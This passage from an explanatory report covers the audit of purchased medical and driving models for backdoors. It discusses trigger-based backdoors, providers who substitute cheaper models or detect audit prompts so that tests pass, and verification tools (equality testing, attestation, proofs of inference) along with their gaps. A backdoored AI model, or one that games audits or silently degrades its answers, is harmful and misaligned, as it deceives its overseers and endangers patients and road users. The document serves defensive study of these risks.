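DeBackdoor did better than several methods that use the weights, but this doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues. An auditor with the weights can also run DeBackdoor, so extra access can only help. On road signs with a colour-filter trigger, DeBackdoor caught 96% of backdoored models, while Neural Cleanse, a well-known weight-based method, caught 51%. Popovic and colleagues took most of the rival methods' figures from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the methods. They attribute the rival methods' failures to mistaken assumptions about backdoors, and don't claim that access to the weights is a disadvantage. Neural Cleanse, for example, expects the attacker's class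 to have a much smaller trigger than any other class.

DeBackdoor and BProm also need more than strict black-box access, because both require a score for every class. Casper and colleagues count access to such probabilities as grey-box, and Cen and Alur rank it above black-box access. When Popovic and colleagues made their measure behave more like a count of changed labels, detection became much worse. A hospital whose service returns only "disease" or "clear" therefore could not expect to match the published results. It could reasonably ask for scores in its contract, at least for audits, since Cen and Alur accept that auditors may need such access in addition to queries.

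Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, with a starting presumption and a threshold of evidence for overturning it. This works well for questions such as whether a model misses more disease in one group of patients, because the auditor can say what a faulty model's results would look like. With a backdoor, the auditor first has to specify what kind of trigger to test for. DeBackdoor does this with templates, so a negative result covers only the triggers those templates describe. The choice of presumption also matters, because a model the law presumes clean stays on the market when a search finds no backdoor, whereas a provider required to prove its model clean could not do so with any number of queries.

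For backdoors, Casper and colleagues are right that an audit should go beyond queries. The main objection, which Cen and Alur take seriously, is that providers fear losing trade secrets. To reduce that risk, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their programs on the provider's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work at a secure site, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model before the provider runs them on the real one. Access to training data and records would help too, because auditors could look for poisoned examples directly.

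### From test models to products

None of the three detection studies tested a commercial medical or driving service, and none used medical images. The test data closest to either application was GTSRB, in which each picture shows a single road sign. A camera in a moving car records whole scenes, in which a sign may occupy a small part of the frame.

Measuring a detector's success on a commercial product would require the provider's cooperation. Someone would have to plant a backdoor in a copy of the product and give the auditor both versions without saying which was which. If an auditor tested the product as sold and found nothing, nobody could tell whether the detector had missed a backdoor or there was none.

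Many products also return outputs that don't suit these tests. DeBackdoor and BProm are designed for classifiers with a fixed list of answers, but a lane detector returns lines, a laser-scan detector returns boxes, and CxrReportGen Premium returns a written report. To search for a trigger in a lane detector, the auditor would first have to decide what counts as success, such as moving the lane two metres to the left, and then find a smooth measure of progress towards it. Popovic and colleagues leave text and speech to future work.

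The templates also don't cover several triggers that researchers have used against medical and driving models, such as an unusual arrangement of cones or the movements of nearby cars. Adding a template can be simple once someone has described the attack. In Joe and colleagues' intensive-care experiment, the trigger was a pattern of gaps in a table of 17 measurements over 48 hours. An auditor could search for these patterns by switching some of the 816 cells between "measured" and "missing", much as DeBackdoor alters pixels, but would have had little reason to try this before the attack was known.

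## Whether the model that was audited is the model that answers

An audit describes the model that answered on the day of the test. The provider can replace that model during the contract, so the customer also needs evidence that the audited model is still the one answering.

### The condition a service has to meet

Zhou and colleagues define service integrity as a condition on every input x that the customer might send:

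- D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε

As before, M* is the contracted model and S is whatever actually answers. A language model can answer the same request x in many ways, so S(x) and M*(x) stand for the probabilities of all possible answers. D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, measured by a method that the customer and provider agree on in the contract, and ε is the largest distance they accept. For a classifier that returns only the probability of disease, D could be the difference between the two probabilities. If the contracted model gives a film 0.81 and the service returns 0.80, D would be 0.01. Zhou and colleagues add a second condition, that the bill matches the computing the service did.

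ε usually can't be zero in practice, because computers round their results at each step, so the order of the steps affects the final result. In the arithmetic most programs use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that a model's results change with the low-level software and the number of requests the server processes together. If two possible next words are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word may then differ.

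A commenter on the forum post *a system overview for near term low trust ии compute* objects that common serving software gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that DeepSeek's current code does so even when the number of simultaneous requests varies. A contract that fixed the hardware and software could therefore set ε to zero, but the provider would breach it by buying a different type of processor.

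### Why the two might differ

A provider can save money by answering with a smaller model or a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also describes a more innocent case, in which a provider sends requests to a different version when the advertised one is busy. The customer sees an ordinary answer in each case.

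A provider can also change its service for only some inputs. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, Anthropic stated in the document it published with its model Fable in June 2026 that Fable's answers would silently get worse if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier language models. The policy was public, but a customer could not tell which answers it had affected. Although the policy had nothing to do with radiology, it shows that a large provider can make S differ from the underlying model on selected requests, and may do so for reasons other than fraud or sabotage.

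### Comparing answers with a reference copy

Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced, compares a service's answers with those of a copy that the auditor trusts. For an open model, the auditor can run the published weights. The test then works as follows:

1. Choose about 25 prompts, and collect about ten answers to each from the service and ten from the reference copy.
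2. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token.
3. Add the average agreement between two answers from the service to the average between two from the reference, and subtract twice the average between one of each.
4. Shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and repeat the calculation. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result as large as the real one, conclude that the sources differ.

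Step 3 estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The estimate should be close to zero if the service runs the same model as the reference. If two answers from the same source agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and two answers from different sources agree at 9, the estimate is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6.

With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against various forms of quantization and a watermark in the text, meaning that it detected a typical change about three times in four. It was much weaker against 16-bit weights, a mild and common form of rounding. When Gao and colleagues substituted a completely different model, the test always detected the swap, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where it did so about 75% of the time.

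In the summer of 2024, the researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies, each serving one Llama model. Eleven did not match Meta's published weights, even though the researchers accepted either full-precision or 16-bit weights as a match. Some were further from Meta's weights than a different company's model would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that one of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and reports that no provider saw the results before publication.

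The eleven failures are not evidence of backdoors, because quantization, watermarks, reused stored answers and incorrect settings all change a model's answers. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any such change. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that even an honest provider's default instructions can shift every answer slightly. A backdoor is meant to leave ordinary answers unchanged, so a provider that served Meta's model with a backdoor added could pass the test while an honest provider with quantized weights failed it.

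### Closed models and rare changes

CxrReportGen Premium has no published weights, and the older open version is a different product, so a hospital has nothing independent to compare the service with. As Zhou and colleagues note, the customer of a closed model can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, which may reveal a change since the first sample. The comparison will not reveal a substitution the provider made before that sample.

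A customer who buys through a reseller can sometimes compare the reseller's answers with those from the original company's service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) made this comparison for unofficial services and found that answers sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed statistically from the official ones. According to the paper, passing the test would not certify that a service supplies the model it claims to, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor tried.

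The test also misses a change that affects only inputs containing the trigger, unless one of the auditor's prompts happens to contain it. If none does, the test reports a difference 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider, however many answers the auditor collects per prompt.

Random substitution is hard to detect too. Suppose the provider sends a share s of all requests to another model. The average features of its answers then move by s times the full difference between the models, and because MMD squares that movement, it becomes

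- MMD with partial substitution = s² × MMD with full substitution

At s = 10%, only 1% of the signal is left. *API-TAIL* reports that other tests had no power to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests once auditors adjusted them to tolerate honest differences in settings. Its own method looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the claimed model. It detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 settings tested, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints.

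A dishonest provider can also try to recognise the audit. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that identifies well-known test questions, answers them with the genuine model, and uses a cheaper model for everything else.

### Evidence that only the provider can supply

Three other methods produce evidence about how the service calculated an answer. All of them start from a fingerprint of the model, a short string calculated from its weights. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. The auditor records the fingerprint of the model it tested, and the customer later checks whether the service's model still matches it.

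In **hardware attestation**, a chip in a protected machine fingerprints the software that the machine loads at startup and, if the provider has set it up to do so, the model file. The chip signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in, and the hospital checks the signature. Zhou and colleagues report that protected mode slows most language-model queries on NVIDIA's Hopper processors by less than 7%, and that the slowdown nearly disappears for larger models. The hospital must trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack protected hardware. A fingerprint is also useful only if someone has examined the software or model it identifies. Apple publishes the software images for its Private Cloud Compute service so that outsiders can examine them.

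To give a **proof of inference**, the provider publishes a fingerprint of its weights, called a commitment, and then proves mathematically that those weights produce a particular answer from a particular input. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights and, if the proof is zero-knowledge, learns nothing about them.

This is possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose the provider claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. The customer picks a random list of numbers r and checks whether A(Br) = Cr. If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about 69 billion steps and the check about 50 million. Proofs of inference also test equations at random points, but they cover the whole model and don't require the customer to hold the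 tables.

Producing a proof still takes a lot of computation, although the amount has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 18 days, assuming a separate proof for every token. Solberg's system, Sable, proves a whole sequence together, and took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor for 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the answer and costs about 6.4 cents. The proof takes up 135 megabytes and is not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open models.

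Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The proof was about 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check. The provider needed 72 to 94 times as much processor time as ordinary service requires.

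Both systems prove answers from a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which removes the rounding problem but changes the model. In Solberg's tests of one 32-billion-weight model, the most likely next token in the whole-number version differed from the original's at about 14% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies produced in the ordinary way matched FlashProve's whole-number model throughout. A provider therefore can't serve its usual model and prove the answers afterwards. It has to serve the whole-number version, so the auditor should test that version.

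The customer also needs to check what a proof covers. In FlashProve's main benchmark, the researchers checked one token per request, although they also tried checking every token. Solberg, who is promoting a rival system, points out that FlashProve would accept a reply that someone had cut short. A draft X-ray report could therefore pass even if it stopped just before the sentence about a collapsed lung.

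**Activation commitments** require much less computation but provide weaker guarantees. A model produces millions of intermediate values, called activations, as it works. The provider commits to them when it answers, and a checker later inspects some of them. TOPLOC uses fingerprints that tolerate small rounding differences, but the checker needs a copy of the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) removes this need by having the provider reveal the activations and weights along one path through the network. On a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM, an earlier proof system, took 388 seconds to prove an answer from the same model. The customer received about 3.4 megabytes and checked them in 12 milliseconds. These checks would soon detect a substitute model, because it would differ almost everywhere,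 but they would probably miss a change to a few neurons unless the path crossed them.

| Method | What it establishes | Cost | Largest model shown | Must the provider take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Answers to the test prompts resemble the reference | Under $1 per audit | 70 billion weights | No, but the auditor needs a reference |
| Hardware attestation | The machine loaded software and a model with a known fingerprint | Under 7% for most queries | At least 7 billion | Yes |
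| Proof of inference | This answer follows from the committed weights and this input | 41 to 94 times normal computing | 400 billion | Yes |
| Activation commitment | The inspected intermediate values fit the model | Milliseconds | At least 7 billion | Yes |

The last column shows the main obstacle for a hospital, which is its dependence on the provider. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 20 defences against a dishonest provider and found that customers could use only six on their own. Five of those hide the customer's data, and the sixth is model equality testing. All ten cryptographic and hardware mechanisms need the provider's cooperation.

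A hospital can ask for these proofs in its contract, but it may not find a vendor that sells them. Ticong reports that Anthropic has announced no plan to use FlashProve in its commercial services and describes the code as unmaintained. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that a company named Attestable has raised $20 million for similar work, with early results from a single processor. None of these demonstrations used a radiology model. An ordinary X-ray classifier is far smaller than the language models in the table, so its size should not be an obstacle.

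A vehicle maker is in a better position because it holds the component's file. It can fingerprint each update itself and confirm that its cars run the file it tested, even if the supplier has encrypted the contents. This check fails if the supplier encrypts the file differently for every car, or if the component sends some of its work to a server.

### An update on a Tuesday

Suppose an auditor finishes testing an X-ray classifier on a Monday. The hospital keeps the 2,000 test films with their scores, and the auditor records the model's fingerprint. The provider plans an update for Tuesday. The table covers three cases. In the first, the provider installs an ordinary retrained model. In the second, the new model gives the same answers as Monday's except on films with a trigger. In the third, the provider cancels the update, but Monday's model already had a backdoor.

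| Check on Wednesday | Ordinary retraining | Change only on triggered films | Backdoor already present on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the 2,000 films again | Scores shift | No difference | No difference |
| Hardware attestation | New fingerprint | New fingerprint | Monday's fingerprint |
| Proof for every answer | Proofs fail | Proofs fail, at least on triggered films | Proofs pass |
| Activation commitment | Checks fail | Checks may pass | Checks pass |

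Resending the films is the only check the hospital can do alone, and at $2.18 per 1,000 images it would cost $4.36. Retraining changes nearly every score by more than rounding would, so comparing the old and new scores should reveal an ordinary update, unless the provider recognises the films and sends them to Monday's model.

Attestation reveals the update in the first two cases but does not show which of the two occurred. The hospital learns only that the fingerprint has changed, and a security patch to the serving software might change it too. The auditor would have to test the new model and might still miss the backdoor. But the hospital would know on Wednesday that Monday's report no longer applied. It could stop using the service until someone had examined the update, or ask for the old version back. The law determines whether the provider must also notify a regulator.

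Proofs are more informative in the second case. A provider that kept Monday's model could use it to prove every ordinary answer, because the two models agree on those films. It could not prove the answer for a triggered film, because Monday's model classifies that film as "disease" and the service returned "clear". The same applies if someone hides the rule in the surrounding software. Nobody has to read that software, as long as the hospital checks each proof against the film it sent and the answer it received.

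Proving every answer might be too expensive. Solberg's 6.4 cents is about 29 times the price of one CxrReportGen Premium report, although proofs for that product would probably cost less because its language model is smaller. The hospital could instead ask for proofs of a random 1% of answers, choosing them after the answers arrive. If an attacker triggered the backdoor on 100 films, the chance of checking at least one would be

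- 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

In the third case, every check correctly passes. The service runs the contracted model, so S(x) = M*(x) and the distance D is zero for every film, with or without the trigger. The provider could also prove its test results. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how to attach such a proof to a published evaluation, so that customers need not take a developer's figures on trust. The hospital would then have proof that the committed model classified 95% of the 2,000 films correctly and that the same model classified today's film. If today's film shows a diseased lung and carries the trigger, the model will classify it as clear, and the hospital will receive a valid proof that the committed model gave that answer.

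If investigators eventually find the backdoor, the hospital can use the fingerprints stored with each answer to identify which films the affected version read and which patients to call back.

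## Limiting the harm of a backdoor that has not been found

A proof can be valid even when the model's answer is wrong, so a hospital also needs protection that works without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. It can alter each film before the model receives it, average several answers, or compare the answer with one from another source. Because the hospital would apply these measures to every model, it would face their drawbacks even when the model is clean.

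### Filters in front of the model

A filter sits between the customer's application and the service, and either flags suspicious inputs or cleans them. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, described an early filter for customers who receive only a label:

1. Send the picture to the service and note the label.
2. Multiply every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, with white as the upper limit, and send the five brightened copies.
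3. Calculate the share of copies that receive the original label.
4. Flag the picture if the share is above a chosen threshold.

An ordinary picture loses detail as it gets brighter, so the label a model gives it tends to change. When a picture with the trigger is brightened, a backdoored model usually keeps giving it the attacker's label. A theorem supports this, but it covers the extreme case in which there are as many poisoned training examples as clean ones. In the experiments, 5% to 10% of the data was poisoned.

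Against six attacks, the filter's average AUROC was 0.93 on one set of everyday images and 0.91 on another. Four older filters averaged between 0.73 and 0.80, and performed close to chance when the trigger was a slight warping of the image. An AUROC does not show how many clean images a filter would block in use, because that depends on the threshold. Checking the copies in one batch made the service about 5% slower, but a customer who pays per image would pay six times as much.

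Guo and colleagues also tried to defeat their own filter. They trained a backdoored model to label pictures containing the trigger correctly when they were brightened, and the filter's AUROC fell to 0.467, slightly worse than guessing. However, a little random noise greatly reduced that backdoor's success rate. They add that the filter may fail on simple image sets such as GTSRB, a dataset of German road signs, probably because the model also keeps the right label for many clean signs after brightening.

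An X-ray classifier with only two labels could pose a similar problem. Multiplying a film's pixel values by 11 turns most of it white, and the model must still assign one of the two labels. If it labels white images "clear", every healthy film will keep its label through all five copies and look suspicious. Guo and colleagues did not test medical images.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BDFirewall*, clean the picture instead of flagging it. Their filter sends no extra queries, and the customer needs only a small set of clean pictures similar to its own. It works in three stages:

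- The first finds any area that does not fit its surroundings, cuts it out and paints in plausible content.
- The second estimates any faint pattern spread over the whole picture and subtracts it.
- The third adds light noise to break up nearly invisible triggers, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

The order of the stages matters. When the researchers added the noise first, the success rate of a simple patch rose from 2% to at least 25%, because adding and removing the noise had blurred the edges that the usual first stage detects. The next table gives results on CIFAR-10, the set of small everyday images, with the stages in their proper order.

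| Trigger | Attack success rate, before and after cleaning | Clean accuracy, before and after | Correct answers on cleaned pictures that had the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 95.0%, 2.4% | 91.3%, 87.1% | 84.7% |
| Faint picture blended in | 99.9%, 4.0% | 93.5%, 88.5% | 74.7% |
| Slight warping | 89.7%, 2.8% | 91.2%, 85.6% | 84.4% |

Across four types of model, cleaning cut the attack success rate by 95 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by 3.8 points. Training the filter on a different set of pictures from the one it had to clean lowered clean accuracy by a further 5.3 points.

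A loss of 3.8 points may be too much for a hospital. In the earlier example of a network that sends 100,000 scans a year, 100 of them with a trigger, it would add about 3,800 errors to prevent at most 100. The hospital could instead send both the original and the cleaned scan, and have a radiologist check whenever the answers differ. That doubles the bill for the service, but the filter's mistakes would then take up a radiologist's time instead of changing a diagnosis.

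The first stage carries a particular risk in medicine because it removes things that look out of place, which may include a tumour in a lung. Li and colleagues tested only everyday images, so nobody knows how often the filter would paint over disease. Anyone using it should make sure the radiologist sees the original film.

BDFirewall failed against a backdoor triggered by the colour green on a car, because the colour was part of the car and there was no added trigger to remove. The BDFirewall researchers consider such attacks rare, since the attacker can't add the trigger to an arbitrary picture. This is more reassuring for X-rays than for driving, where researchers have used traffic cones and a delivery rider as triggers. These are ordinary parts of a street, and a filter that erased them from the image would be dangerous.

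Speed is another obstacle in autonomous driving. The filter takes 0.12 seconds per picture, but a camera that records 20 frames a second delivers a new one every 0.05 seconds. For batches of 64, a version with a single denoising step was about eight times faster, but accuracy on pictures with a patch, after cleaning, fell from 85% to 44%.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Random noise can disable a fragile trigger, and it can also provide a mathematical guarantee. In randomized smoothing, the customer makes many copies of a film, adds different random noise to each, sends them all to the model and averages the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues, who proved that some backdoors are undetectable, also analysed this method as a defence.

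Let σ be the typical size of the noise added to each pixel, and d the distance between the original film and the attacker's altered version (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if d is much smaller than σ, the two films get almost the same averaged answer. The proof holds however the trainer built the model, provided its outputs stay within a fixed range, as probabilities do.

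The noisy copies of the two films overlap heavily when d is small, so the model receives nearly the same collection of pictures in both cases. For normally distributed noise, a standard formula gives the most that an averaged probability can differ between the two films:

- 2Φ(d / 2σ) − 1

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z.

| d divided by σ | Largest possible difference in the averaged probability |
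|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 38 |
| 2 | 68 |
| 4 | 95 |

The guarantee weakens gradually as the change grows, and by the last row it offers almost no protection. An attacker who knows σ can plan to use a larger change. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a damaged message, could keep their signature backdoor working when the noise is small compared with the attacker's change.

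Suppose an attacker hides a 512-digit binary signature in a film by using the last binary digit of 512 pixels. About half of those pixels change, each by one of 255 steps between black and white, so

- d ≈ √256 / 255 ≈ 0.063

on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. With σ = 0.125, the averaged probability can move by at most 20 points. The film would look grainy but perhaps still be usable. A visible patch of 20 by 20 pixels, each changed by half the scale, gives d = √(400 × 0.25) = 10. The same protection would then require σ = 20, or noise twenty times the whole range from black to white, which would obliterate the film.

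Smoothing is therefore most useful against tiny digital changes, including the signatures that no query-based audit can find, but it gives almost no guarantee against a sticker on a road sign.

Adding noise reduces accuracy, because noise that hides a signature can also hide a small tumour. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the averaged model stays accurate if the true answer changes smoothly between similar inputs, and that the loss grows with σ. A hospital can measure the loss without relying on that assumption by sending its 2,000 test films with several levels of noise. With 100 copies per film, the standard error of the average is at most about 5 percentage points. The service then costs 100 times as much, or about 22 cents a film at $2.18 per 1,000 images.

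Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic about smoothing in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They point out that an attacker who wants the model to misdiagnose one particular film can also corrupt its answers to all similar films, so the averaged answer will be stable but wrong. The model's overall accuracy hardly drops, because those films are a tiny share of all possible ones.

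The two papers are compatible. The 2022 guarantee limits how much a small change to a film can alter the model's answer, while the 2024 objection concerns a film that triggers the backdoor without being changed. Ji and colleagues' attack on the skin-cancer system also required no change to the chosen photograph, and it worked on slightly noisy copies too.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

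The 2024 paper proposes querying the model far from the suspicious input instead of near it. It compares this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody has seen. The method works only if the correct answers follow a known kind of rule.

The simplest such rule is linear. If f is linear and has no constant term, then for any r

- f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

Suppose the correct answer for two numbers a and b is 3a + 2b, and a backdoored model gives 0 for the input x = (4, 5) when it should give 22. The customer picks a random r, say (10, 7), and sends r and x + r = (14, 12). The model answers 44 and 66, and the customer subtracts to get the correct answer, 22, without sending the input that carried the trigger.

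The model may also be wrong on some random inputs. If it is wrong on 5% of them, at least one of the two answers is wrong at most 10% of the time. Repeating the procedure 15 times with a new r each time and taking the majority answer cuts the chance of an error to about 1 in 30,000. The attacker cannot prevent this, because the customer picks r after the attacker has finished the model.

This argument requires x + r to be as random as r. That is true if the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, but real measurements don't. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adding a random picture to a film can produce values above 1, where the model may never have been accurate. Without wraparound, the distribution of x + r also depends on x, which the attacker may have chosen.

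Goldwasser and colleagues solve this for linear rules with a geometric method, which also allows a constant term:

1. Pick a random point in the region of allowed inputs.
2. Draw a line from x through that point to the edge of the region.
3. Pick a second point on the line, in such a way that it too is equally likely to be anywhere in the region.
4. Send both points to the model, and extend the straight line through its two answers back to x.
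5. Repeat several times and take the median.

The customer needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not depend on how many values the input contains. Learning a linear rule from scratch would take at least about as many examples as the input has values. But the last step magnifies small errors, because the two points tend to be far from x. With n values in the input, the basic method guarantees an answer within δ only if the model is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For a film of 50,176 pixels and a tolerance of 0.1, the model would have to be accurate to within about one ten-millionth. A second version magnifies errors less, but it assumes the noise in the true answers is harmless.

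The paper gives related methods for polynomial rules and for some rules on yes-or-no inputs, such as short decision trees. Each method relies on the correct answers nearly following a rule of that type, which the customer generally has to assume, although the customer can check the model's ordinary accuracy on random samples. Goldwasser and colleagues know of no general description of the data for which backdoor removal is possible.

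Medical images have no known structure of this kind. Adding two chest X-rays pixel by pixel does not produce an X-ray of a third patient, and no known formula derives the diagnosis of the combined image from the two original diagnoses. The linear method also assumes that every point in the region is an equally likely input, but almost every random arrangement of pixels is static, and a classifier's 95% accuracy on real X-rays does not carry over to static.

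The method needs the real relation between the measurements and the outcome to be close to linear. Using a linear model, like one of Joe and colleagues' intensive-care models, does not by itself meet this requirement. The method might suit a service that estimates a quantity from a few measurements by a well-understood formula, although a customer who knew the formula well would have little need to buy a model.

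### A second opinion from another vendor

A hospital can also run every film through models from two suppliers and compare their answers. Lie Detector compares two suppliers' models before use, whereas this check continues during use and does not require the hospital to see inside either model.

Suppose each of two classifiers is wrong on 5% of films and they make their mistakes independently. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

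- 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%

At 200 scans a day, the two models disagree on 19. If a radiologist needs five minutes for each, reviewing them takes 95 minutes a day, nearly all of it spent on ordinary mistakes. But if one model has a backdoor, the two will also disagree on about 95% of films with the trigger. The radiologist can then catch the error by reading the film correctly, even without recognising an attack.

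Real models share some of their mistakes. The next table compares independent errors with errors that have a correlation of 0.5, an invented figure.

| Out of 200 scans a day | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | 19 | 9.5 |
| Both right | 180.5 | 185.25 |
| Both wrong, with no warning | 0.5 | 5.25 |

The second column has ten times as many undetected errors, though a hospital might welcome it because it halves the radiologist's extra work. A low rate of disagreement between two models is a good sign only if both are very accurate.

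A second model helps least when it shares the first model's backdoor, because both would give the attacker's answer and the hospital would see no disagreement. This is a realistic concern because Ji and colleagues found that developers often reuse the same few pretrained networks. Models with no common component may still respond to the same trigger if their training data is similar. Tao and colleagues found that triggers for one clean model usually worked on others trained on overlapping samples. Before paying for a second opinion, a hospital should ask both vendors which base models and datasets they used.

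With three independent models the hospital could accept the majority answer without a radiologist. If one has a backdoor, the attack succeeds only when at least one of the other two also errs:

- 1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.8%

If two of the three models share the tampered component, the attacker's chosen output wins the majority vote, and the hospital is worse off than if it had sent every disagreement to a person.

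Abtahi and colleagues, who reviewed poisoning attacks on healthcare models, propose a scheme of this type called MEDLEY. It runs several deliberately different models and shows clinicians where the models disagree, without merging their answers. Nobody has validated it as a defence against backdoors in a working hospital. A trial would have to measure how much the models' errors overlap and how clinicians respond to the disagreements.

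### The clinician's own reading

A radiologist who reads each film is an independent check only if the model's answer does not influence the reading. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who graded mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. In the main set of 40 mammograms, 12 of the suggested grades were deliberately wrong.

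| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Even the most experienced group gave the right grade less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The experiment probably overstates the danger for an obvious finding, such as a large collapsed lung, because neighbouring grades on its scale are easy to confuse. It is more relevant to an early cancer that an attacker might want a hospital to miss and that a radiologist working without help might have been unsure about.

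Radiologists can reduce the bias by recording their own finding before they see the model's, so that the suggestion cannot affect that finding. But they then read every film in full, so a service bought to save reading time saves little. A faster compromise is to do this only for a random sample and for all films on which two models disagree, and to hide which model gave which answer. If both models make the same error on a film outside the sample, the radiologist still sees the wrong draft before reading the film.

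Draft reports create a further difficulty because the model can leave out a finding. A radiologist who corrects the text without looking at the image will not notice the omission.

### Cross-checks and limits in a vehicle

A vehicle has no time for a second reading, so engineers have to build the check into the system. Using several sensors does not provide this check if a single model combines their data, as Chaturvedi and colleagues showed with a reflective plate. In a cross-check, a separate model interprets each sensor's data and another program compares the results. A sticker that changes how the camera model classifies a sign does not affect radar, and a map may record a stop sign at that junction. Comparison with a road map could also have exposed the lane detector's error in Han and colleagues' test before the vehicle reached the trees.

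The comparison program must tolerate ordinary errors. If two detectors are each wrong in 1% of frames, independently, they disagree in about 2% of them. At 20 frames a second, that is one disagreement every two and a half seconds, and a car can't brake each time. The program could wait for five disagreements in a row, which takes a quarter of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres. A trigger that works in most frames would soon cause five disagreements in a row, but a dirty lens would also cause them.

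Engineers can also limit the vehicle's actions, whatever the model's output. For example, a simple program might refuse any steering command that would accelerate the car sideways by more than 1 metre per second squared. If the car has 0.8 metres between its side and the lane marking, a false lane position would then take at least

- √(2 × 0.8 / 1) ≈ 1.3 seconds

to push it over the line. At 100 km/h the car travels 35 metres in that time. The limit does not keep the car in its lane, but it gives a cross-check or an attentive driver time to act. A tighter limit would give more time but could stop the car from swerving around a child.

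A safety rule needs information that doesn't come from the model it is meant to check. "Never drive into an object" offers no protection if the program gets its list of objects from a backdoored detector that has left out a pedestrian. The rule could instead use a separate source, such as a radar that can trigger emergency braking regardless of the detector's output. The radar might also trigger braking for a metal drain cover, so engineers have to balance the risk of missing pedestrians against the risk of needless stops, which can cause rear-end collisions.

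When a check fails, the system needs a safe fallback. A hospital can withhold the model's answer and put the film in the ordinary reading queue. A car can slow down, hand over to a driver who is ready, or stop away from traffic. In both cases, the fallback must work without the suspect model, because a car that uses the suspect lane detector to find the edge of the road may pull over into a ditch.

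An attacker can also exploit the fallback. If a sticker that would have made cars run a stop sign instead makes them halt, someone could use it to block a busy junction. This loss of availability is much less dangerous than a collision. It is also easier to investigate, because the maker can record where its cars fall back, and a cluster of unexplained stops at one junction would lead an investigator to the sticker.

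## What medical-device, vehicle and AI rules require

None of the main rules on medical devices, vehicles and AI explicitly requires a company to search a purchased model for backdoors. Several require companies to manage the risks their suppliers create, and the EU's AI Act names data poisoning. Most of these duties fall on the company that sells the finished device or vehicle, even if it can only query the model inside.

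### Which clinical software counts as a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. A classifier sold to find disease on chest X-rays is therefore a device. Congress has excluded some other healthcare software, including administrative programs such as schedulers. It has also excluded decision-support software that does not analyse medical images or signals, works from ordinary medical information, gives its recommendations to a health professional, and lets that professional check the basis for them.

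X-ray classifiers remain devices because they can't meet the condition on images. A language model that reads a patient's notes and suggests a medicine to a doctor may fall outside the rules. The FDA relaxed its position on such tools in January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency will not enforce device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. The FDA would then not review how the supplier trained the model. The law relies on the doctor to catch mistakes, despite the risk of automation bias.

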